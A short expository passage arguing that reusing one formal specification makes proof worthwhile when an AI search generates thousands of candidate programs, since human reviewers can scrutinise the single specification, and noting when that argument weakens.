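Reuse of the specification is also the best argument for proof in an AI search. If a search produces ten thousand candidates for the same task, people can review one specification instead of ten thousand programs. They then have time to spend days on the specification, test it against the reference and have several experts read it. The argument is weaker when the specification is nearly as complicated as the program, or when people keep changing it during the search.
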